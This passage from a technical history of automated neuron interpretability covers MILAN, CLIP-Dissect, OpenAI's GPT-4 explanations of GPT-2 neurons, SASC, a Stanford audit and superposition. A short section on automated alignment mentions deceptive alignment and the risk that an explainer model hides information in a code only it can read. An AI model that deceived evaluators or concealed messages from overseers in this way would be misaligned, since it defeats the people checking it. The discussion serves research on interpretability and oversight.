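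Hernandez and colleagues tested MILAN on networks they had left out of its training. They used BERTScore, which measures how similar two texts are in meaning and wording, to compare its descriptions with descriptions written by people. MILAN scored 0.31 to 0.38 on four networks, compared with 0.27 to 0.34 for the captioning model alone and 0.21 to 0.25 for Network Dissection. Mu and Andreas's formulas scored at most 0.03, partly because a string of ANDs and ORs doesn't read like a sentence.

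Agreement among the human descriptions was 0.17 to 0.27, even lower than their agreement with MILAN's. MILAN didn't necessarily describe neurons better than people did, though. Its descriptions averaged 2.7 words, against 4.5 for people's, and used a much smaller vocabulary. A short, conventional phrase may well resemble three people's descriptions more than those descriptions resemble each other. MILAN also made some obvious errors, such as describing a set of brass instruments as "noodle dishes" and a neuron for sea life as "similar color patterns".

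The descriptions were still useful for finding neurons. Hernandez and colleagues audited 12 networks that other researchers had trained on photographs with faces blurred to protect privacy. They searched MILAN's descriptions for words such as "face" and "eyes", then visually inspected the matching neurons. They found 142 neurons that responded to unblurred human faces, compared with 213 in networks trained on ordinary photographs. Several of the 142 seemed to respond mainly to women's faces or to Asian faces.

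Another experiment used the descriptions to edit a network. The researchers trained a classifier on pictures of ten kinds of object, half of which had the correct name written in a corner. On test pictures with a random name in the corner, its accuracy was 58.8%, compared with 69.9% on pictures without misleading text. MILAN's descriptions mentioned text, words or letters for 300 of the 1,024 units examined. Removing just 13 of these raised accuracy on the misleading pictures by 4.9 percentage points. When the researchers chose units by the same ranking but ignored the descriptions, the gain was less than one point, so the descriptions did contribute something. (The researchers used the misleading pictures to decide when to stop removing units. Without them the gain was 3.1 points.)

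MILAN later became a baseline for MAIA, an agent that runs its own experiments on neurons. Atkinson and Feucht (2024) report in *Automated Interpretability* that human judges clearly preferred MAIA's explanations to MILAN's in a test on artificial neurons with known meanings.

### Matching neurons to words with CLIP

MILAN removed the need for labelled pixels but required 60,000 human descriptions. *CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) avoided both by using CLIP, an existing model trained on pairs of images and texts. CLIP turns images and texts into vectors, and it is trained to give an image and its caption similar vectors.

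CLIP-Dissect takes any collection of images and any list of words. First, it uses CLIP to compute how well each word fits each image:

$$P_{i,j} = I_i \cdot T_j$$

Here $I_i$ is the vector for image $i$ and $T_j$ is the vector for word $j$. The method then runs the same images through the subject model and records each neuron's average activation on each image. Finally, it labels each neuron with the word whose fit across the images best matches the neuron's activations. Oikarinen and Weng mostly used the 20,000 most common English words as candidate labels.

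CLIP-Dissect's accuracy depends heavily on how it measures the match. The best measure resembles MILAN's weighted score, since a word scores higher for fitting the neuron's top images and lower for fitting other neurons' top images too. Oikarinen and Weng compared measures on the output neurons of ResNet-50, a larger image classifier, where the correct label for each neuron is known because it is the name of the class the neuron stands for. Choosing from the 1,000 class names, CLIP-Dissect was right for 95% of the neurons with the best measure but for only 15.9% with cosine similarity, a standard way of comparing two lists of numbers. On a scene classifier, CLIP-Dissect found the right name for 58% of the output neurons whose class was in Broden, and Network Dissection for 44%.

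CLIP-Dissect could name concepts that were absent from the images it used. With a collection that contained no dogs, it named the correct breed for 46 of 118 dog neurons, presumably because CLIP rates some pictures as slightly more like one breed than another.

It was also much faster. Oikarinen and Weng timed each method on five layers of ResNet-50:

| Method | Form of explanation | What people must label | Time |
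|---|---|---|---|
| Network Dissection | One listed concept | Pixels in every image | Over 4 hours |
| Compositional explanations | Formula of listed concepts | Pixels in every image | Well over 14 hours |
| MILAN | Short description | Sets of image regions, for training | 55 min 30 s |
| CLIP-Dissect | One word from any list | Nothing | 3 min 50 s |

Output neurons are easy to test because training gives each one a single named class. Hidden neurons have no such class, so Oikarinen and Weng asked people to rate how well each label described the ten images that activated the neuron most. The labels averaged 3.57 out of 5, against 2.61 for randomly chosen words. CLIP-Dissect ignores where in an image a neuron responds, so it sometimes confused a pattern with an object that has it, for example by labelling a neuron "zebra" when it probably detected stripes. The labels fitted the top 0.1% of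 most activating images quite well, but were often only loosely related to images sampled from the top 1% and 5%.

### Why freer explanations are harder to check

IoU penalises labels that are too broad, but it needs labelled pixels, and nobody has labelled every place where a description like "grass near animals" applies. Tests of free-form explanations therefore relied heavily on the images that activated a neuron most. Researchers either asked people whether an explanation fitted those images or compared it with descriptions people had written of them.

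*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) gives the example of a neuron that responds to pets, in a dataset of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. "Pet" and "animal" both fit all three images that activate the neuron, so a rater who sees only those images can't tell which label is better. IoU also counts the three images that don't activate it, so "pet" scores 1 and "animal" scores 0.5.

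As one remedy, *CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024) gave each explanation to an image generator and measured how often the generated pictures activated the neuron more than ordinary photographs did. A useless explanation would score about 0.5 and a perfect one 1. On neurons near the end of six networks, CLIP-Dissect averaged between 0.78 and 0.95, but MILAN only between 0.44 and 0.65. The test may be somewhat unfair to MILAN, because it often produced vague phrases such as "white areas", which an image generator may not draw well even when they are accurate. Kopf and colleagues reply that being too abstract to draw also counts against an explanation.

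Having more candidate explanations also makes it easier for one of them to fit by luck. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, worked out how much this matters. Suppose the score is accuracy, meaning the share of images on which the concept is present exactly when the neuron is active. With $n$ randomly sampled images and $|C|$ candidate concepts, every measured score lies within

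$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(2|C|/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of its true value, with probability at least $1-\delta$. For 10,000 images and $\delta = 0.05$, the margin is 2.3 percentage points for a list of 1,105 concepts and 3.7 points for 12 billion formulas. That is a surprisingly small price for so many more candidates, and about two and a half times as many images would make up for it. The margin is much wider for IoU when concepts are rare, because only images that contain the concept or activate the neuron count towards $n$. The result also assumes that the images are a fair sample of the inputs one cares about, and a study of text had already shown how much can go wrong when they aren't.

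### The interpretability illusion in BERT

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied BERT, a language model Google released in 2018. They gave it about 625,000 sentences from Quora questions, two collections of Wikipedia text and a set of novels. For each sentence, they took a vector of 768 numbers from the final layer and treated each number as the activation of a neuron.

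The pattern in neuron 221's top-activating examples depended on which collection of text was searched. Among the Quora questions, they were about the meaning of songs. In one of the Wikipedia collections, they were sentences that began with dates and described historical events. In the novels, they described characters taking out things like a document or a walkie-talkie. Anyone who had searched only one of these collections would have found a clear pattern and probably stopped there.

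To find out how common this was, the researchers looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences were top-activating or chosen at random. Two annotators read each set, and both found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons but only 14% of the random sets. For random directions, which combine all 768 numbers with arbitrary weights, they found patterns in 82% of the sets. The samples were small (25 neurons and 33 directions), and the review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that the paper gives no confidence intervals. Still, the patterns were clearly no evidence that the neurons were special. Across the four collections, neurons had an average of 2.5 different patterns.

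This contrasts with Network Dissection's rotation experiment, in which random directions matched far fewer concepts than neurons did. The two results don't necessarily conflict, since the networks and tests were very different. Bau and colleagues required a match with one of a fixed set of concepts across a whole dataset, while Bolukbasi and colleagues accepted any pattern that people noticed in ten sentences.

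Bolukbasi and colleagues give three causes for the illusion. First, the collections occupy different regions of BERT's vector space, so moving in the same direction leads to different kinds of sentence in each. Second, nearby sentences within a region tend to be about similar things, so the sentences furthest along almost any direction are likely to have something in common. Third, people vary in how readily they see patterns. One annotator reported 23 patterns for 24 sets of sentences, while another reported 23 for 40 sets. A few unusual sentences also ranked highly for many neurons. A question about a Dr. Dre lyric was in the top ten for 56 of the 768 neurons, but the illusion persisted when the researchers removed such outliers.

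Some directions did have a consistent meaning. For 1.9% of pairs of neurons and common words, the word became steadily more or less frequent in all four collections as the neuron's activation rose, which would almost never happen by chance. But the top ten sentences were a poor way to find such directions. The researchers recommend testing every explanation on several datasets. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) reports that the choice of text still determines which features of a sparse autoencoder can receive a score at all. Testing on more text can expose an explanation that fits only one collection, but like a high IoU, it doesn't show that the model uses the direction.

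## GPT-4 explains the neurons of GPT-2, 2023

In 2021, Bolukbasi and colleagues found that people see patterns in the top-activating sentences of almost any direction in a language model. An explanation of a neuron therefore needs a test that doesn't depend on whether people find it convincing. Steven Bills and nine colleagues at OpenAI proposed one on 9 May 2023. They had GPT-4, then the company's latest model, write a short explanation of each neuron in GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2. In a separate call, GPT-4 predicted the neuron's activations from the explanation alone. The closer the predictions were to the real activations, the higher the explanation scored. The process needed no human labels, so the researchers could run it on all 307,200 neurons, but most of the explanations scored low.

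### Explain, simulate and score

*The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023) describes how the OpenAI team collected its evidence. The team ran GPT-2 XL on 60,000 random 64-token excerpts from its training data and recorded how strongly every neuron activated on every token. For each neuron, GPT-4 received the five excerpts with the highest activations, listed with one token and its activation per line. (Atkinson and Feucht give different numbers, 50,000 excerpts and the top 20.) The prompt also included a few worked examples. InfoQ's *OpenAI is Using GPT-4 to Explain Neurons' Behavior in GPT-2* (2023) gives a typical result: "the main thing this neuron does is find phrases related to community".

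Some explanations are about spelling and others about meaning. Given OpenAI's prompt, GPT-4 explained a neuron in layer 5 as "words ending in 'amy'" and one in layer 42 as "phrases implying successful achievement or performance". Both examples appear on the project page for *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*.

Next comes the simulation. The simulator, also GPT-4, reads the explanation and a new excerpt, but not the real activations. For each token, it predicts an activation on a scale from 0 to 10. The simulation score is the correlation between the predictions and the real activations. If $a_t$ is the real activation on token $t$, $s_t$ is the simulated one, and $\bar{a}$ and $\bar{s}$ are their averages, the score is

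$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t-\bar{a})(s_t-\bar{s})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t-\bar{a})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (s_t-\bar{s})^2}}$$

A perfect prediction scores 1 and a useless one about 0. The sums run over the tokens of all the excerpts together, not over each excerpt separately.

Suppose a neuron responds strongly to days of the week and less strongly to months, but the explanation mentions only "days of the week". On an invented text of six tokens, the activations might be:

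| Token | We | met | on | Monday | in | May |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 4 |
| Simulated activation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 |

The real activations average 2 and the simulated ones average 1. Subtracting these averages leaves −2, −2, −2, 6, −2, 2 for the real activations and −1, −1, −1, 5, −1, −1 for the simulated ones. The products of these pairs add up to 36. The squares add up to 56 and 30, so the score is 36 / √(56 × 30), or about 0.88.

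If the explanation were "days and months" and the simulator predicted 6 for both "Monday" and "May", the score would be 0.93. "Prepositions", with a 6 for both "on" and "in", would score −0.46. The wrong explanation therefore scores far lower, but the complete explanation scores only slightly higher than the one that leaves out months, because the strongest activation dominates the sum. The overall scale of the predictions doesn't affect the score. The explanation that leaves out months would still score 0.88 if the simulator had predicted 3 for "Monday" instead of 6.

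Scoring an explanation by simulation improved on asking people whether it fits a neuron's top-activating examples, because the score drops when the simulator predicts activations where there are none. Unlike the IoU score of Network Dissection, the correlation between simulated and real activations also uses the strength of each activation, so it requires no threshold.

### Which texts to score on

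The score depends heavily on which excerpts the simulator is tested on. Random-only scoring, as OpenAI called it, uses a random sample of excerpts, but many neurons activate so rarely that the sample may miss them. If a neuron activates on one token in 10,000, ten random excerpts of 64 tokens have about a 94% chance of containing no activation, which leaves the correlation undefined. A polysemantic neuron may also have no short explanation that predicts its activations well on random text.

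The OpenAI researchers therefore relied mainly on top-and-random scoring, which mixes random excerpts with top-activating ones. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023), a Stanford audit of the results, reports that OpenAI used five of each. This method is more lenient because an explanation can score well by covering only the neuron's strongest behaviour.

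In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) measured how much of a neuron's effect its top examples leave out in ResNet-50, an image classifier. They set each neuron to zero in turn and recorded how the network's predictions changed on each image. The 0.2% of images that activated a neuron most accounted for only about 1.5% of its total effect, and the top 10% for about 31%. One neuron responded to snow and skiing at high activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones. Language models may behave differently, but this is a good reason not to treat a neuron's top examples as a summary of what it does.

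Mixing in top-activating excerpts also lets a simple rule score points without using the explanation. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, reanalysed OpenAI's published data for 400 neurons, on which GPT-4's simulations had an average score of 0.160. Each neuron's file lists the five top-activating excerpts first. Chen predicted 1 for every token in those five excerpts and 0 for every other token, ignoring the explanation and the text. This rule averaged 0.227 and beat GPT-4's simulator on 287 of the 400 neurons. Giving every token its excerpt's true average activation scored 0.288.

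GPT-4 wasn't cheating in this way, because it didn't know which excerpts were the top ones. An explanation that correctly describes the kind of text in the top excerpts also deserves some credit for separating them from the rest. Still, predictions can score above GPT-4's average without any information about which words activate the neuron.

The random excerpts are a weak check on overly broad explanations. If a neuron responds only to "Wednesday" and the explanation is "days of the week", the mistake affects the score only when another day appears in the sample. EleutherAI, an open research group that later developed scoring methods that need less compute, raised this objection to randomly sampled counterexamples.

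### Ablation scoring

A second score tests whether the simulated activations are good enough for GPT-2 itself to use. The researchers replaced the neuron's real activations with the simulated ones, let the model continue its calculation, and measured how much its predictions of the next token changed. For comparison, they also replaced the activations with the neuron's average, which carries no information about the text. Atkinson and Feucht give the formula as

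$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}_x\left[\mathrm{AvgJSD}\big(m(x, n{=}s(x)) \,\|\, m(x)\big)\right]}{\mathbb{E}_x\left[\mathrm{AvgJSD}\big(m(x, n{=}\mu) \,\|\, m(x)\big)\right]}$$

Here $m(x)$ is the probabilities that the model gives to each possible next token throughout text $x$. The notation $m(x, n{=}s(x))$ means that simulated activations replace the real activations of neuron $n$, and $m(x, n{=}\mu)$ means that the neuron's average activation replaces them. AvgJSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ, averaged over the positions in the text. $\mathbb{E}_x$ is the average over texts.

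Suppose that replacing a neuron's activations with their average changes the model's output by 0.010, and replacing them with the simulated activations changes it by 0.004. The score is 1 − 0.004/0.010 = 0.6. A perfect simulation scores 1, and one that does no better than the average scores 0 or less. This score depends on the scale of the simulated activations, because the model behaves differently if it receives a 6 instead of a 0.6. The OpenAI team set the scale using the correlation between simulated and real activations. Oikarinen and Weng found that fitting the scale directly to the ablation score gives noticeably better results but takes more computation.

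Atkinson and Feucht call ablation scoring the gold standard, but it takes a lot of compute, so OpenAI mostly used correlation scoring instead. When Oikarinen and Weng adapted both methods to ResNet-50, they found that the ablation score grew roughly with the square of the correlation score. Their best explanations, which describe a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts, averaged 0.38 on correlation but only 0.07 on ablation. The one-word labels from CLIP-Dissect averaged 0.19 and 0.02. Oikarinen and Weng also report that most of OpenAI's explanations scored close to 0 on ablation when only random text was used. A moderate correlation score can therefore overstate how much of a neuron's role an explanation captures.

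An explanation could get a perfect ablation score without describing what the neuron makes GPT-2 more likely to write. The simulator predicts only when the neuron activates, and GPT-2's own weights determine how those activations affect the output.

### What the scores showed

OpenAI reported explanations that scored at least 0.8 for over 1,000 neurons, while Huang and colleagues counted about 1,700. Even by the higher count, these are only about 0.6% of the model's neurons, and Huang and colleagues found high error rates among their explanations. Lee and colleagues note that the 1,000 best-explained neurons were mostly in the early layers, and OpenAI admits that most of the well-explained neurons "are not very interesting".

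A list of tokens can almost entirely explain a neuron that responds to words ending in "amy". To find less trivial neurons, the researchers compared GPT-4's explanations with a lookup table that predicts a neuron's activation on each token from its average activation on that token. The table ignores context, so neurons it predicts poorly are more likely to depend on the surrounding text. Using comparisons like this, Dan Mossing, one of the researchers, found neurons that respond to similes. Others on the team found a neuron for breaks in a pattern and one for "don't stop". InfoQ also mentions neurons for expressions of certainty and for things done correctly.

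Jeff Wu, one of the project's leaders, gave two reasons for the low scores in a TechCrunch interview excerpted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Tool Attempts To Explain Language Models' Behaviors*. Many neurons activate on five or six different things with no apparent pattern, and others have a pattern that GPT-4 fails to find. A low score alone doesn't show which reason applies.

OpenAI paid contractors to explain some of the neurons, and their explanations were somewhat better on average than GPT-4's. People were also still better simulators. More capable explainers wrote better explanations, but according to Atkinson and Feucht the improvement was slow, while scores dropped sharply as the subject model got larger. OpenAI suggests the drop may be because later layers are harder to explain. It was probably the most discouraging result, since the method was meant to be used one day on the company's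 largest models.

Human raters gave GPT-4's explanations much higher marks than they got from simulation. An explanation can look very good next to a neuron's activations and still be a poor basis for predicting them. Lee and colleagues had five of their own team rate explanations without knowing which prompt had produced them, and those from OpenAI's prompt averaged 4.37 out of 5. The neurons all had an original score above 0.35, so the sample was easier than usual. But in a separate test on neurons chosen by the same rule, the simulation score averaged only 0.23, partly because the simulator was weaker than GPT-4.

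### Attempts to raise the scores

To improve an explanation, the researchers asked GPT-4 for possible counterexamples, ran them through GPT-2, and had GPT-4 revise the explanation based on the activations. For example, if the first explanation of a neuron were "the word 'stop'", GPT-4 could suggest sentences with and without "don't" before it. If only "don't stop" activated the neuron, GPT-4 could narrow the explanation. Leo Gao, another of the researchers, had noticed early on that the explanations tended to be too broad, which is hard for the explainer to detect from top-activating examples alone. The revisions raised scores. Using different activation functions (the rule, such as ReLU, that turns a neuron's weighted sum into its activation) in the subject model also raised scores, but this requires training a new model.

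Lee and colleagues suspected that a list of tokens and numbers was needlessly hard to read, so they tried showing the explainer the plain excerpt followed by a list of its most active tokens. This raised the average score on random neurons from 0.096 to 0.125 with GPT-3.5 as the explainer, but only from 0.121 to 0.124 with GPT-4. Since GPT-3.5 did about as well as GPT-4 with the clearer prompt, neither the prompt nor the explainer seems to have been the main obstacle in this range. The simulator could have been a bottleneck. OpenAI's method needs the probabilities that the simulator assigns to its possible answers, which GPT-4's public interface didn't provide, so Lee and colleagues had to use a version of GPT-3.5 as the simulator.

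To test the explainer separately from the neurons, the OpenAI researchers created 19 "neuron puzzles", which are artificial activation patterns designed to fit a known explanation. If GPT-4 gets a puzzle wrong, the cause can't be that the neuron has no good explanation. Lee and colleagues later used the puzzles to compare prompts, by measuring how close GPT-4's answers were in meaning to the correct ones. The clearer prompt scored slightly higher (0.866 against 0.856), but with so few puzzles the difference was barely distinguishable from chance.

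The largest improvement came from giving up on neurons. Gao's idea was to search for directions in a layer's activations that are easy to explain. The search starts from a random direction and repeats two steps:

1. GPT-4 explains the direction from its top-activating examples and simulates its activations, just as it would for a neuron.
2. The program holds the simulated activations fixed and adjusts the direction to increase their correlation with its real activations.

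The second step works because the direction's activation on a token is a weighted sum of the layer's activations, so the program can calculate how the score changes with each weight. In effect, GPT-4 proposes a concept and the program finds the direction whose activation best matches it. This resembles TCAV, except that in TCAV a person supplies the concept.

In layer 10, the directions had an average top-and-random score of 0.718, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. An average direction scored better than about 98.5% of the neurons. The comparison is biased toward the directions, because the search selected them for this score, while GPT-2 wasn't trained to make its neurons easy to explain. It also doesn't show that GPT-2 uses the directions. But it does rule out that the neurons scored badly simply because GPT-4 couldn't write accurate explanations or simulate activations from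 them, since the directions would then have scored badly too.

### A step towards automated alignment research

OpenAI presented the project as part of a plan to automate alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as people intend. The company argued that an automated method, unlike inspection by hand, should improve with each new generation of models. It eventually wanted to examine its largest models for safety problems before and after release. The Decoder's *OpenAI tests whether GPT-4 can explain how AI works* adds that the researchers were particularly interested in deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during evaluation but would pursue different goals once in use. OpenAI acknowledged that its method was still far from detecting dishonesty.

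The scaling results weaken this argument somewhat. Better explainers help only if they improve faster than subject models become harder to explain, and in these experiments the second trend was much stronger. However, the experiments covered only a narrow range of subject models and used an explainer from 2023.

The plan also relies on an AI system to inspect other AI systems, which is a problem if the first system can't be trusted. The Decoder quotes the researchers as hoping that smaller, trustworthy models could do the work, or at least help them learn enough to develop more robust methods. An explainer could also hide information in its explanations. If GPT-4 wrote in a code that only GPT-4 could read, the explanation would score well but people would learn nothing from it. The researchers checked for this by asking people to judge explanations, and found that people preferred the ones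 with higher scores. Oikarinen and Weng still recommend using different models as the explainer and the simulator, since two copies of one model may misunderstand a concept in the same way.

OpenAI acknowledged other limits of the method. A short explanation cannot fully describe a neuron with complicated behaviour, and some neurons may represent concepts for which people have no words. The explanations also describe only the text that a neuron responds to, not how the neuron affects what the model does next. OpenAI's example is a neuron that activates on full stops, which might cause the model to capitalise the next word or might count sentences. Because an explanation describes only a correlation, not the mechanism behind it, even one with a high score could fail on unusual text.

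The procedure also took a lot of compute. Lee and colleagues measured OpenAI's explanation prompts at 2,338 tokens on average. At that length, explaining every neuron in GPT-2 XL once takes about 720 million tokens, not counting the simulations.

On 30 August 2023, OpenAI disclosed a bug in how it had run GPT-2. The researchers had used a faster version of GELU, the model's activation function, instead of the original, so the activations behind the explanations and scores were slightly wrong. For GPT-2 Small, which OpenAI had added to its published data in July, the typical error was 0.009, and one activation in a hundred was off by at least 0.084. The company said the model behaved very similarly with either version, so the bug is unlikely to account for the low scores.

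The published data and code stayed useful longer than the specific results. Neuronpedia, a website for browsing the internals of language models, adapted OpenAI's prompt for newer explainers such as GPT-4o. In 2026, *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* still used the simulation score as one of its four measures.

### Testing an explanation with new text

In the same month, *Explaining black box text modules in natural language with language models* (Singh, Hsu and colleagues, 2023) introduced Summarize and Score (SASC), which scores explanations in a different way. SASC explains any "text module", the paper's term for anything that turns a text into a single number, such as a neuron's activation averaged over the words of a sentence, or a model that predicts how a small region of the brain responds to language.

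SASC first runs a large collection of three-word phrases through the module. It takes 30 phrases at random from the 50 with the highest responses and asks GPT-3 for five candidate explanations. For each candidate, GPT-3 then writes ten sentences that fit the explanation and ten that don't. The score is the difference between the module's average responses to the two sets:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[f(\text{Text}^+)] - \mathbb{E}[f(\text{Text}^-)]}{\sigma_f}$$

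Here $f$ is the module, $\text{Text}^+$ and $\text{Text}^-$ are the related and unrelated sentences, and $\sigma_f$ is the standard deviation of the module's responses to ordinary text. If a module averages 2.0 on the related sentences and 0.5 on the unrelated ones, and $\sigma_f$ is 0.75, the score is 2. SASC keeps the candidate with the highest score.

Simulation tests whether an explanation predicts the activations on existing text, whereas SASC tests whether text written to fit the explanation activates the module, so it doesn't depend on the right words appearing in a random sample. If the explanation is "days of the week" and the module responds only to "Wednesday", GPT-3 will probably write sentences about other days as well, which will lower the score. But SASC can miss that an explanation is too narrow. If a module responds to all sports, "tennis" can get an excellent score, because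 the test doesn't reveal that football also activates the module. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that SASC describes only what produces the largest responses.

They tested SASC on 54 artificial modules with known explanations, such as "related to math". Each module measured how close a text was in meaning to its explanation. SASC found an equivalent explanation 88% of the time, compared with 75% when GPT-3 summarised the top phrases without a scoring step to choose between candidates. The scoring step helped more when the responses contained a lot of random noise, with figures of 68% and 46%.

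The 88% success rate is probably optimistic for real neurons, because each artificial module had a single meaning that fitted into a short phrase, and many neurons don't. Atkinson and Feucht also note that the three-word phrases came from the same collection of datasets as the modules, so relevant phrases were easy to find. When Singh and colleagues instead took the phrases from a randomly chosen dataset in the collection, the success rate fell to 67%.

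They then tested SASC on a real model, BERT, by explaining 1,500 directions that an earlier study had learned from its activations. Like Gao, they didn't use the model's neurons. They compared SASC's explanations with 31 that people had written for the earlier study. SASC's explanation scored higher in 61% of cases, and its average score was 1.6 standard deviations, against 1.0 for the human explanations. For one direction, people had written "Word 'left'", with a note that it was the verb, and SASC produced "leaving or being left". The comparison favours SASC, because it picks the best of five candidates by the same score, while the people had written theirs without knowing about the test. SASC's scores fell towards BERT's later layers, much as OpenAI's had in GPT-2.

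## Why most neurons scored badly, and the move to learned features, 2023

GPT-2's neurons may have scored badly because GPT-4 explained them poorly, because OpenAI's scoring method was flawed, or because neurons were the wrong things to explain. In September 2023, an audit by Huang and colleagues at Stanford found that even the highest-scoring explanations were often wrong. That autumn, two other groups used a second network to learn directions from a model's activations, and explanations of these directions scored better than explanations of neurons.

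### An audit of the best explanations

Huang and colleagues treated each explanation as a claim that the neuron activates on everything the explanation describes and on nothing else. They tested 300 explanations, drawn at random from the roughly 1,700 with a simulation score of at least 0.8. To check whether the described text activated the neuron, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fitted the explanation and write a sentence around each. To check whether anything else did, they searched a large body of text for tokens that activated the neuron and asked GPT-3.5 whether each one fitted the explanation. They then checked the test sentences by hand and removed the faulty and ambiguous ones.

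On average, 64% of the examples that fitted an explanation activated the neuron (precision), and 50% of the examples that activated the neuron fitted the explanation (recall). The F1 score, which combines the two, averaged 0.56. GPT-4's explanations were wrong about half the time, but they did contain real information, since explanations paired with random neurons scored 0.

A neuron explained as "days of the week" also activated on "Google" and "Facebook" when they followed the word "on", and it missed days that didn't follow "on". Another neuron, explained as "small or minor changes, issues or improvements", responded about as strongly to words like "major" and "significant". Huang and colleagues read 100 explanations whose neurons also activated on text the explanation didn't cover, and in at least six cases that text included opposites like these. More often the extra text was unrelated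 to the explanation but formed a coherent concept of its own, as one would expect of a polysemantic neuron.

The audit set a strict standard by counting any activation above zero, however weak. OpenAI had claimed only that these explanations covered most of a neuron's strongest activations, but a researcher who wants to know when a neuron is active needs explanations that meet the stricter standard.

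The F1 scores had a correlation of −0.1 with GPT-4's own scores, so among these 300 explanations a higher simulation score was no sign of a better explanation. (All 300 had scores between 0.8 and 1. A correlation is hard to detect in such a narrow range, and the simulation score may still separate good explanations from terrible ones.)

Huang and colleagues give an example of how a half-wrong explanation can get a perfect score. Suppose a neuron activates only on "2000", and GPT-4 explains it as "year 2000 and 2001". The mistake lowers the score only if "2001" turns up in one of OpenAI's five random excerpts. If a share $p$ of all excerpts contains "2001", the probability of this is

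$$1-(1-p)^5 \approx 5p$$

If one excerpt in a thousand contains "2001", the error goes unnoticed about 199 times out of 200. In the audit, half of the sentences written to fit the explanation would contain "2001", so the explanation's precision would be 50%.

### Testing whether GPT-2 uses the neurons

The audit also tested whether the neurons play the role in GPT-2's calculations that their explanations imply. Given "The year after 2023 is", GPT-2 should continue with 2024. To test a neuron explained as "years", a researcher runs the model on "The year after 2000 is", records the neuron's activation, and substitutes it for the neuron's activation in the 2023 run. If that neuron carries the year, the model should now answer 2001. Huang and colleagues used this procedure, called an interchange intervention, on tasks such as converting miles to kilometres and naming a country's capital.

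They found no task in which changing a single neuron changed the answer as predicted. They also swapped groups of neurons chosen by GPT-4's explanations and scores, at random, or by directly measuring which neurons were active on the relevant tokens and inactive on others. GPT-4's choices did about as well as random ones, except for neurons related to numbers. Direct measurement did far better. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons it ranked highest accounted for 80% of the layer's effect.

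The failure with single neurons is little evidence against the explanations. If hundreds of neurons jointly represent a year, changing one of them will do almost nothing even if its explanation is perfect. The result for groups is stronger evidence against the explanations, because some neurons did matter and GPT-4's explanations were little help in finding them.

### Doubts about English

Huang and colleagues suspected that ordinary language was part of the problem. One of GPT-4's explanations was "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", which leaves it unclear whether the neuron should activate on a question mark. More than 30% of the explanations contained "related to", as in "mentions of pizza and related food items", which could cover all Italian food, the ingredients of a pizza, or both. A researcher reading 300,000 stored explanations can't ask GPT-4 to clarify each one,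 as two people could in conversation.

They considered restricting explanations to a more precise subset of English, but people would then need training to read them, and a programming language might serve better. It is easy to imagine a program that describes a neuron responding to words ending in "amy", but much harder to imagine one for a neuron responding to phrases that imply success. In the audit, explanations about form, such as spelling, had higher precision than the rest (0.78 against 0.62).

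If each neuron gets only one explanation, more precise wording wouldn't help with a neuron that responds to several unrelated things. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) gave such neurons several descriptions. The groups that published in the autumn of 2023 instead explained learned features rather than neurons.

### Superposition

One proposed explanation for the low scores was superposition, the hypothesis that a network spreads its concepts over overlapping directions. A layer of 512 neurons outputs 512 numbers, which define a point in a 512-dimensional space. At most 512 directions in that space can all be at right angles to one another. Far more can be almost at right angles, and that number grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

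Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that small networks can learn to use this. They trained networks to store five artificial signals of differing importance in two dimensions. When the signals were usually all present, a network stored only the two most important ones, at right angles. When each signal was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs, with the signals in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

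The signals interfere with each other. Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a signal of strength 1 also registers as 0.31 on each of its two neighbours and as −0.81 on the other two. ReLU removes the negative values, and a small threshold removes the 0.31. But if both neighbours of an absent signal are present, it registers as 0.62 and may seem to be present too. The arrangement therefore works well only when signals are rare enough to seldom occur together. Each of the two axes also responds to several signals, so a neuron on either axis would be polysemantic.

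Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was very unclear how far their results would generalise to real networks. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) reported examples of both superposition and neurons with a single meaning in real language models.

But polysemantic neurons don't prove superposition. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists three other ways they can arise, and Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) give another in *Towards Monosemanticity*. Suppose a network has one on-or-off neuron and four equally common inputs, A, B, C and D, each followed by its own token. If the neuron is on only for A, the network predicts perfectly after A and has to guess among three tokens otherwise. Its average loss, the usual measure of prediction error, is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron is on for both A and B, the network always guesses between two tokens, and its loss is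 ln 2, or about 0.69. Training would therefore favour the neuron with two meanings, even without superposition. Bricken and colleagues, at Anthropic, had tried to train language models without superposition and found that the neurons were still polysemantic. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), later disputed that superposition had caused the best-known cases of polysemantic neurons.

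### The sparse autoencoder

If a layer does store concepts as overlapping directions, the next problem is to find them. The BERT directions that Singh and colleagues explained in May 2023 came from an early attempt at this. The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a simpler method, and Bricken and colleagues credit Sharkey and colleagues with having concentrated on it before they did. It is a small second network that takes in a vector of activations $\mathbf{x}$ and tries to output the same vector, after rewriting it as a sum of a few learned directions. The encoder computes how active each feature is:

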